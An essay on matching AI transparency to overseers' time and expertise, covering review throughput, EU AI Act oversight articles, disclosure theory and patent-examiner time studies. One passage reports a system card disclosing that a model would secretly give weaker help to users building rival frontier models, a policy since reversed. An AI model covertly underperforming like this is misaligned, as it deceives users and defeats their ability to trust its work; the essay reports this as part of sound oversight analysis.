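# Matching AI transparency to the time and expertise of its overseers

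## What do overseers of AI need besides information?

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) need time and expertise as well as information. Their job is to check an AI system or its outputs and step in when something goes wrong. Transparency gives them information they can't do this without, such as developers' test results, logs kept by companies that use AI, and the explanations some systems attach to each answer. But more transparency doesn't always mean more oversight. Even with a complete set of documents, a person can check very little in ten minutes, or in a whole week if they don't understand what they are reading.

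An *overseer* is anyone tasked with checking an AI system or its outputs, from a person approving one action to a regulator judging a whole model. *Disclosure* is information about an AI system or its outputs that reaches an overseer or the public.

### Who oversees, and what they decide

The most familiar kind of overseer approves single outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist looks at the scan and decides whether to accept or override the result. A manager who signs off an AI-drafted report has the same role, as does a programmer who lets an AI agent (a system that plans, acts through software tools and adjusts to the outcome) run a command. These overseers make a great many decisions, each of them narrow. When they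 oversee agents, they may also have only a brief chance to decide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a finding from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

An external evaluator gives one verdict on a whole model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one large language model, reports tests by METR, an independent evaluation group, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR asked, among other things, whether Mythos 5 could take over AI research and development. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's conclusion that the model probably could not do so fully and reliably on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

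A regulator decides whether a company has broken a rule and what the company must change. Regulators can often compel further disclosure and bring in expertise they lack. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them. The Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors.

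Members of the public also act as overseers when they decide whether to use a product, how far to trust it, and whether to complain. The Fable 5 card originally disclosed that the model would, without telling the user, give weaker help with building rival frontier models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. As thezvi recounts, readers objected loudly and the company reversed the policy within 48 hours. Disclosure led to correction here, but only because enough people noticed the passage and Anthropic chose to respond.

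### Conditions for effective oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the means to intervene; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it; self-control, which fatigue can take away; and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly. Disclosure contributes directly to epistemic access but does little for the other three. Disclosure alone doesn't provide full epistemic access either, because the overseer still has to make sense of what is disclosed.

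Overseers benefit from both *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or a particular codebase, and *system expertise*, which is knowledge of how the AI system works and where it fails. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student answers in their own fields. The participants had sample solutions and 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many checked every test in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. The participants knew the subject well enough to grade the tests themselves, but they still asked for insight into the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions, among other things. The workshops recorded their experiences and wishes but didn't measure the share of grading errors they caught, so it's unclear how much this insight would have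 helped.

A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still add little protection if the reviewer tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. Ghanem (2026) quantifies this for software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The rate of undetected flaws equals the builder's average rate of introducing flaws times the checker's average rate of missing them, plus a covariance term that is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose an AI model introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks, and a checker misses 20% of *seeded errors*, which are known flaws planted to test the review. If the two fail independently, 2% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If the checker instead misses half of the model's own flaws, the figure rises to 5%. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 2.5, the coincident-failure ratio.

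The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, because a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The broader claim is that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together. Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

### The throughput constraint

However capable and independent the reviewers are, they have a fixed number of hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as a *throughput constraint*:

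V × L ≤ C

Reviewers run short of time when the number of cases that need review in a given period, multiplied by the minutes each case takes at the depth the institution requires, exceeds the minutes they have available. They then leave some cases unread or read each one less thoroughly, which lowers the *detection rate*, the share of real flaws they find.

A single document can break the constraint. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, so V is 1 and, at an assumed four minutes a page, L is 1,276 minutes, or about 21 hours for one reader. A reader with an eight-hour day has a C of 480 minutes, which covers 38% of the load. That is enough to read 120 pages at four minutes each or to spend a minute and a half on every page. Halving the assumed time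 per page still leaves more than ten hours of reading. The estimate also excludes *verification cost*, the time and effort of checking whether a particular claim is right.

In practice, readers skip parts of these cards. thezvi, who regularly publishes reviews of them, writes that at this length one has to accept some things without checking them closely. In September 2026 Anthropic published another card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts its length at more than 200 pages, which would take at least 13 more hours to read at the same pace. The June card opens with a two-page summary that takes eight minutes to read, but a reader who stops there depends on its accuracy. For 16 days, until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, the summary described the alignment risk (the risk from the model's own misbehaviour) as "low", while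 the body of the card described it as "very low".

People who approve single outputs are under pressure from the volume of material. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who then needs hours to correct it. They estimate that the author of an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has roughly reversed those shares. Overloaded reviewers sometimes let problems pass. Tate and Yang's evidence is an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so the percentages are impressions.

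Outsiders can't easily tell when reviewers are letting more errors through, as Naito shows with an example. In an office that handles 1,000 AI outputs a month, 2% of which contain an error, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors find 16 and miss 4. If the volume doubles while reviewing hours stay the same, and the detection rate falls to 50%, they find 20 and miss 20. The office records more catches than before, even though five times as many errors go undetected.

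Hiring may not keep up either. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows only by a constant amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there is at first. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load helps much more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. This applies to fields where anyone may submit material, such as patent applications or court filings. It does not apply to a hospital whose own caseload sets the number of scans, where better tools and more staff may well be enough.

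Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It is close to a truism as a statement about hours. The uncertain quantity is L, which depends on who is reading, how deep the review must go and how the material is laid out.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act writes several of these needs into law for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires the company that supplies such a system (the provider) to give the organisation that uses it (the deployer) instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that the deployer can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. More complete instructions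 are usually less concise, and the article leaves providers to decide how to balance the two.

Article 14 turns to the people who do the checking. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
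- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- halt the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

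None of the three articles specifies how much time a reviewer must have, per case or in total. They do require deployers to keep logs for at least six months and, for remote biometric identification, they normally require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, including reviewing time. One could argue that "necessary support" implies enough time, or that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at 15 seconds a case, but the text does not settle the question. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on all three articles, which could settle it.

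The effect of oversight requirements will depend heavily on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a deployer has named and trained an overseer, but finding out whether the overseer has enough time takes something closer to an experiment, such as planting errors to see how many the overseer catches.

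These provisions do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council also softened a separate duty on expertise. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

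The three articles do not govern the 319-page card, because general-purpose models fall under a different chapter of the Act. That chapter's obligations for providers have applied since August 2025.

### Where a recent framework places time and expertise

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, is more specific than the Act about what an overseer needs. It defines oversight as deliberate monitoring combined with intervention, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It separates oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches many cases for declining accuracy and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal or contractual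 duties.

The framework classes expertise as a human factor, along with motivation and behaviour, and available time as an organisational factor, along with resources and the division of responsibilities. The radiology example lists time for reviewing AI outputs under the organisation, separately from the senior radiologist who audits the decisions. A hospital that trains its radiologists well but schedules them too tightly meets the requirement for expertise but not the one for time, which more training can't fix.

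Time and expertise come up again in the detailed preconditions for monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that signs of trouble are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Too little time with the material makes the signs harder to notice, while experience and training affect how the overseer interprets them. Intervention requires authority, skill, and an action that is feasible given the time and effort it takes.

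Gaube and colleagues applied a documentation template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises described oversight arrangements but did not count the errors that overseers caught, and the framework does not quantify how much time or expertise is enough.

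## When does more disclosure make review worse?

A reviewer can always set aside the extra pages of a longer report, which suggests that more disclosure can't make review worse. The statistician David Blackwell proved a precise version of this claim in the early 1950s, so disclosure can backfire only where one of his theorem's assumptions fails.

### The case for more

Blackwell ranked sources of information by what a decision-maker could do with them. Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject an AI system that may have a serious flaw, and will receive one of two reports about it. The second report is a *garbling* of the first if someone holding only the first could produce the second from it, by deleting passages or adding random noise. Blackwell proved that the first report is at least as valuable for every decision and every decision-maker who maximises expected utility if and only if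 the second is a garbling of it.

Half of the proof is simple. A summary is a garbling of the full report, since anyone with the full report could write the summary. A reviewer with the full report can therefore decide exactly as a reader of the summary would, so that reviewer can't do worse, and may do better by using what the summary leaves out. However, the theorem ranks only some pairs of reports. If a new rule adds test results to a report but lets the developer drop its incident logs, neither version is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decision.

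The reviewer in this argument reads at no cost, draws the right conclusion from every page, and faces a writer who doesn't adapt the report to the reader's weaknesses. The economist Herbert Simon attacked the idea of costless reading in 1971, when he pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Christopher Sims gave this a mathematical form in 2003, under the name *rational inattention*. If X is what a person wants to know and S is what they take in, Sims requires that

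I(X; S) ≤ κ

where I is the mutual information (the average amount by which S reduces uncertainty about X, in bits) and κ is the person's capacity. Within that limit, the person chooses what to learn.

Limited attention makes a longer report harmful only if the reader must also work through irrelevant material to discover that it is irrelevant. In Sims's model, readers have limited attention but can direct it to the most useful material without spending any to find it. They would take the same information from a longer report as from a shorter one, unless the added pages offered something better. But someone who opens a long document without knowing which page matters usually has to search for it.

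### Searching a report against the clock

A simple model shows how the cost of searching can outweigh the value of what is there to find. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. Bernard Koopman, who worked on the search for submarines for the US Navy in the Second World War, derived a law for a searcher who covers an area at random. The chance of success climbs quickly at first and then levels off, as more and more of the effort goes over ground the searcher has already covered. For a reader looking for a flaw, the law becomes

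P(t) = q(1 − e^(−t/τ))

P(t) is the chance that a reader finds the flaw within t minutes. The ceiling q is the chance that a reader with unlimited time would find it, which depends on the evidence in the report. The search time τ (tau) is the number of minutes it takes P(t) to reach 63% of q.

Suppose a short report has a ceiling of 0.6 and a search time of 10 minutes. A long report contains more evidence, which raises the ceiling to 0.9, but the evidence is harder to find, so the search time rises to 40 minutes.

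| Minutes available | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 11% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% |
| 20 | 52% | 35% |
| 43 | 59% | 59% |
| 60 | 60% | 70% |
| 120 | 60% | 86% |

A reviewer with ten minutes is almost twice as likely to find the flaw in the short report as in the long one. The two reports work equally well at about 43 minutes, and the long one is better for a reviewer with an hour. Whoever decides how much to disclose therefore needs to know how much time the reader has.

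Extra length hurts reviewers who have little time when it increases search time by a larger factor than it increases evidence. The long report does worse at short time budgets because its search time is four times the short report's, while its ceiling is only one and a half times as high. If a better layout cut the long report's search time to 15 minutes, both would be one and a half times the short report's, and the long report would be at least as good at every budget.

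The number of readers matters too. In this model, five people who each spend ten minutes on the report, search independently and share what they find do as well as one person with 50 minutes. They have a 64% chance of finding the flaw in the long report and 60% in the short one, so the long report is better for a group even when each reader has little time. This fits what happened with the Claude Fable 5 system card, where public readers soon picked out the passage that led Anthropic to reverse a policy. The short report is better for a compliance officer who reads alone for ten minutes.

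The model is too favorable to long reports because adding pages never lowers its ceiling on review quality, so a patient reader always gains. Experiments with a transparent pricing model suggest that extra detail can mislead people even without time pressure.

### People who could see how a model worked

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model, except for one group in each of the first two experiments that had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. The model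 used either two of the facts or all eight. Some participants saw how it worked (a "clear" model), while others saw only its prediction (a "black box").

The two-feature model was simple enough to calculate by hand. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. It did not use the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gave $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. A reviewer who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price.

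People who saw the clear two-feature model understood it best. When they guessed what it would predict, they missed by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with black boxes did.

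| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people with clear models worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning; no difference found with it |

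Experiments 1 and 2 also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People with clear models estimated its price less accurately than people with black boxes, though the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. People with no model did better than both groups. On ordinary apartments the model helped, cutting the average error in the first experiment from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000.

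Judging by the test statistics, the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was modest, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and roughly 0.35 in the second and fourth. Its cause is less clear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the displayed numbers drew people's attention away from the apartment. They also suspected anchoring, in which an earlier figure pulls later estimates towards it, because people in the first two experiments had just written down their guess at the price the model would predict. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the gap remained, which favours the first explanation. The warning is weaker evidence, because telling people to take the unusual layout into account would help both those who had overlooked it and those who had seen it but trusted the model too much.

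"Information overload" also poorly describes the effect of a formula with two coefficients. The clearest sign that quantity matters comes from an unplanned analysis. In the first two experiments, participants shown the clear eight-feature model, which displayed the most information, did worst at guessing the model's output, following it when it was right, and estimating prices.

The participants were lay people on a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the model closely, and the researchers warn that results might differ with experts or other tasks. The researchers were experts themselves, and they could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had seen from the coefficients that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Seeing the model's workings helped specialists find its weakness, but made it harder for people judging one apartment at a time to notice when that weakness caused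 a bad prediction.

### Later tests of the same idea

Later studies have mostly found that extra detail makes little difference to accuracy, rather than reducing it. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a related study of 796 people on the same website. Participants saw charts of the most important features in each of two models that predicted Airbnb rental prices, and had to pick the model that would be more accurate in practice. The charts listed between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. Participants compared whole models, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about single large mistakes.

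Dinu and colleagues also gave some participants a placebo, a chart of random numbers, and found that whether a chart helped depended heavily on the data. With one version of the data, people who saw genuine charts from a simple regression model chose correctly 47% of the time, against 60% for the placebo and 70% for charts made with SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. With the other version, people chose correctly 53% to 55% of the time with the genuine charts and 50% with the placebo. The researchers suspect that some people picked the model with the smaller error on screen, which would explain how random numbers could beat real ones.

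Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, asked 97 people with no programming background to judge whether an AI system had correctly translated questions into database queries. Each person judged 30 translations with one of three levels of explanation. The fullest level took significantly longer to read and seemed to persuade people to accept more of the translations, but overall they were no better at telling correct translations from incorrect ones. Only the group with the middle level improved as the session went on. People given the least information did worse the longer they spent on an explanation, perhaps because they were inventing their own methods of checking.

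When a reviewer has a fixed number of hours, detail that adds reading time without improving accuracy makes review worse. If fuller explanations double the minutes per case and leave the detection rate unchanged, the reviewer gets through half as many cases and finds half as many flaws. None of these experiments limited total reviewing time, so they probably understate the harm of extra detail in a busy office.

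### The quarrel over mandated disclosure

Lawmakers have relied for decades on disclosures whose readers are usually members of the public. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes requiring disclosure in California, Michigan and Illinois. Lenders must disclose the terms of credit, doctors must disclose the risks of treatment, and pawnshops, dog breeders and traffic-violator schools have similar duties. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also reviewed research on whether these disclosures inform people and improve their decisions, and concluded that the disclosures generally do neither.

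Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to a particular technique, not to information in general. In this technique, a lawmaker makes one party give another a standard set of facts for an unfamiliar and complex choice. For it to work, lawmakers must identify a real problem and specify the right facts, disclosers must interpret the rule and assemble the data honestly, and recipients must read, understand and use what they get. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that these steps rarely all succeed. Even if each of ten independent steps succeeded 90% of the time, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. One of their examples is an Illinois law on early loan repayment, which describes how to calculate the unearned interest in a sentence that few borrowers could follow.

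They also argue that mandates do damage because a disclosure rule can take the place of regulation that would have worked better. Ben-Shahar (2014) states the conclusion most strongly in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that grew out of the article: disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Critics think this goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses the book of ignoring many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The law professor Ryan Bubb's review, *TMI?*, says in its subtitle that the best architecture for disclosure is still "TBD" (to be determined).

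Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil took a more hopeful view in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argue that disclosure changes behaviour when people get the information as they are choosing, in a form that fits how they already choose, and when their response gives the discloser a reason to improve. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions because diners see a single letter at the door and the owner has a motive to clean the kitchen. When the information is too technical for that, intermediaries such as journalists, analysts and campaign groups can read it and pass on what matters.

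Both sides expect a disclosure to fail when its readers can't use it, but they disagree about how often lawmakers can avoid that. Studies of whether recipients understood a form tend to miss disclosure's indirect benefits. For example, a newspaper may report the information, or a company may fix a defect to avoid having to disclose it. That weakens the claim that disclosure can't be fixed, but it doesn't show that the typical mandate works.

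Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique applies most directly to members of the public who must judge an AI product for themselves. It applies less to disclosure to external evaluators or regulators, who make similar decisions repeatedly and can ask questions. The deployers who must receive instructions under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act fall in between, because a hospital may have staff who can use the instructions and a small employer may not.

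### Burying bad news

The discussion so far has assumed that the report's writer is neutral, but a company that must disclose something damaging has a reason to make it hard to find. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models this incentive in a setting where every statement is true.

A buyer is deciding whether to take an action that is certain to benefit the seller. The action gives the buyer a gain G with probability α and otherwise a loss L. Without further information, the buyer goes ahead if α exceeds L/(G + L). With a possible gain of 100 and a possible loss of 50, the threshold is one third. The chance that the buyer learns before deciding whether the action would bring a gain or a loss rises with the buyer's attention and with the seller's effort to explain. The buyer's attention is limited, so giving more to one topic leaves less for the others.

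In Persson's model, a product has several aspects, and the buyer doesn't know which of them affect its value. Without a disclosure law, the seller would not mention an aspect that might put the buyer off. If the law requires disclosure, the seller's best response is to disclose that aspect along with many others that are mostly irrelevant. Finding the relevant ones then takes the buyer more effort than it is worth. The buyer picks topics at random or stops reading, so the mandate can leave the buyer no better off than silence would. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here, because the seller designs the report around the reader's limits.

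If regulators require disclosures to be short and plain, the seller in the model responds by changing the product. Suppose a loan carries one large charge that a borrower would notice. The lender can replace it with twenty small fees that add up to the same sum, each clearly described. A borrower with time to check three of them learns nothing important enough to change the decision. Persson calls this "complexification" and suggests that preventing it may require rules about product design. An AI developer that split one safety judgement into forty narrow test scores would put a reviewer in much the same position, whether or not it meant to.

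Company filings offer evidence on whether readers miss information that is openly disclosed. Listed companies in the United States must file a detailed annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, these reports were more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995. Companies usually repeat most of the previous report, so a change in the wording signals that something has happened.

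*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' successive annual and quarterly filings over those two decades. A portfolio that bought shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and bet against companies whose reports had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what standard measures of risk would explain. Changes in the annual reports also predicted later earnings, bad news and bankruptcies.

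Cohen and colleagues found that share prices did not react when the revised reports came out. The returns came only later, when news or earnings announcements revealed the same information. This weakens the case for relying on intermediaries to make up for the public's inattention. Investors include full-time professionals with large sums at stake, yet as a group they missed changes they could have found by comparing two public documents.

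*Lazy Prices* is evidence that investors missed changes in companies' reports, but it doesn't establish that companies buried the changes on purpose or that the reports' growing length caused investors to miss them. Showing that companies buried them on purpose would require evidence that they add more irrelevant text when they have something to hide.

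## What happens when auditors and patent examiners get less time?

Patent examiners and financial auditors, like many overseers of AI, check long, technical material prepared by someone who wants approval. Both groups have worked to time budgets for decades, so researchers can observe what happens when the budgets shrink. Examiners with fewer hours search less, raise fewer of the most time-consuming objections, and grant more patents. Most studies of auditors suggest a similar pattern, although much of that evidence is self-reported.

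### Following examiners through their promotions

A US patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention for up to 20 years. Before granting one, an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office checks, among other things, that the invention is new and not obvious from what people already knew. To do this, the examiner compares the application with the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications. Examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report from GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. In that time they must read the application, search the prior art, write their decisions and answer the applicant's replies.

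An examiner's time allowance depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10% to 15%, because the patent office expects senior staff to work faster. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used these promotions as a natural experiment. It matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, to the career records of about 9,000 examiners.

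| Grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, controlling separately for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
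| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample. From the lowest to the highest grade studied, their hours fell by about half and their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The lowest estimate comes from examiners who were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period.

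Examiners gain experience as they get less time per application, so the study has to separate the two effects. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so a tendency to promote lenient examiners can't explain the result. Promotions also don't follow a fixed timetable, which lets them distinguish the effect of a promotion from that of another year in the job. Supervisors assign applications within each technology group more or less at random, so senior examiners shouldn't receive better ones. Assignment is closest to random from GS-11 upwards, as the most junior examiners received slightly more applications from small companies and individual inventors.

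The grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell the longer an examiner stayed in the grade. Examiners with more than eight years at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If experience made examiners more lenient, the rate would have climbed steadily between promotions. Examiners seem to have become better at finding grounds for refusal with experience, but each promotion took away some of the time they needed to do so.

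Changes in how examiners worked support this account. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that covers it. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner must piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection, from an average of 45%. The share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant, a crude measure of how much examiners searched, fell by 4 points from an average of 55%. Both changes are small compared with the rise in grants.

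The study had no direct measure of whether the extra patents were invalid. It relied partly on renewals, since owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force. Patents granted at GS-14 were more than 20 percentage points less likely than those granted at GS-7 to be renewed after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. Citations by later inventors were a weaker signal. They rose over the early promotions, then fell to about their starting level. Renewal also reflects commercial value, so an owner may let a valid patent lapse because the product failed.

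The biggest complication is that two of the promotions also reduce supervision. Junior examiners need a senior colleague's signature, but at the upper level of GS-13 they can sign their own first decisions, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. In the estimates that control for experience, these two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8-point rise, but only 4.1 of the 21.7 hours lost in artificial intelligence. Either each hour matters more as hours become scarce, or lighter supervision explains part of the increase.

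Frakes and Wasserman favour less time as the explanation. They point out that grants also rose at earlier promotions, which left formal supervision unchanged, and that obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds. The point about obviousness is weaker than it looks, because these rejections take the most work and an examiner avoiding effort would also drop them first.

### Why the default matters

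The law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't set out a ground for refusal in the time available must grant the patent, so applications with flaws the examiner missed become patents. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, adds that examiners had to write out their reasons for refusing a patent but not for granting one, and that granting it was the only sure way to close the file because refused applicants could refile as often as they liked.

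Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of applications don't deserve a patent and examiners find the flaw in 80% of those. They grant every application in which they find no flaw, which is 68% of the total, and about 12% of the patents they issue are invalid. If a cut in hours lowers the detection rate to 55%, the grant rate rises to 78%. The additional patents are all invalid, and the invalid share almost doubles, to 23%. If the law instead required examiners to refuse any application whose merit they had not established, the same cut in hours would hurt inventors with good applications.

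People who oversee AI face the same choice of default. If an agent's command runs unless someone objects within a minute, a hurried overseer lets harmful commands through. If the command waits for approval, a hurried overseer delays harmless ones or starts approving commands without checking them.

### A closer test with drug patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, measured error more directly by checking whether the European Patent Office had also allowed the inventions that US examiners approved. The European office has similar legal standards, but it spends more time on each application and its examiners work in teams.

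The study covered patents on approved drugs. Some protect a drug's active ingredient, while "secondary" patents protect features such as the dosage or how a patient takes the drug. Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for judging them. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a broader search and finer judgement, so having less time should harm the review of secondary patents more.

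The results fit that prediction. The share of US-granted secondary patents that were also allowed in Europe was 9.7 percentage points lower for patents granted in the year after an examiner's promotion than for those granted in the year before. The average share was 86%. For patents on active ingredients, the share was 2.3 points lower, but the comparison included only 162 patents, so the difference could be due to chance. There was no decline before the promotion, and the drop faded after several quarters, perhaps because examiners adapted to their tighter hours. They may also have worked especially carefully to earn the promotion and relaxed once they had it.

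A February 2010 reform helps to choose between these explanations. The office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, and European allowance of secondary patents then rose. The reform had no detectable effect on active ingredients. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it involves no promotion or change in signing authority, so it is the best evidence in either study that the hours themselves matter.

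Promotions also appeared to do less harm when European examiners had dealt with the application first. In those cases the US examiner may have been able to read the European search report, which seems to have made up for some of the lost time.

### What examiners report

Patent examiners say they have too little time. GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners, and in most groups participants said they often don't complete a thorough search. In all six, examiners described working unpaid hours or using paid leave to meet their targets. If examiners make up for lost hours this way, their actual time falls by less than their official allowance does, and the promotion studies understate the effect of a real cut.

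Some examiners also told GAO that applicants take advantage of the time limits by submitting very long lists of earlier patents, or by rewriting their claims after the first decision, when one examiner had only four hours left to respond. The long lists resemble the tactic of the seller in Persson's model, who hides one important fact among many irrelevant ones. Officials explained the lists more innocently, saying that applicants fear being accused of leaving something out.

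The Patent Office's own quality figures are a poor guide to how much the time limits matter. In 2023 it reported that 92% to 98% of patents met each of four legal requirements, but only 84% met all four. GAO found that supervisors did not have to choose work for review at random and could leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner could receive a passing score even if every piece of work reviewed contained an error.

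In 2019 the office raised examination time by an average of about 9%, but GAO found that it had not assessed whether this improved patents. Officials told GAO that extra time brings diminishing returns. That may be true, but the office has not published a test of it. The 2010 reform suggests that two hours still made a difference for difficult applications.

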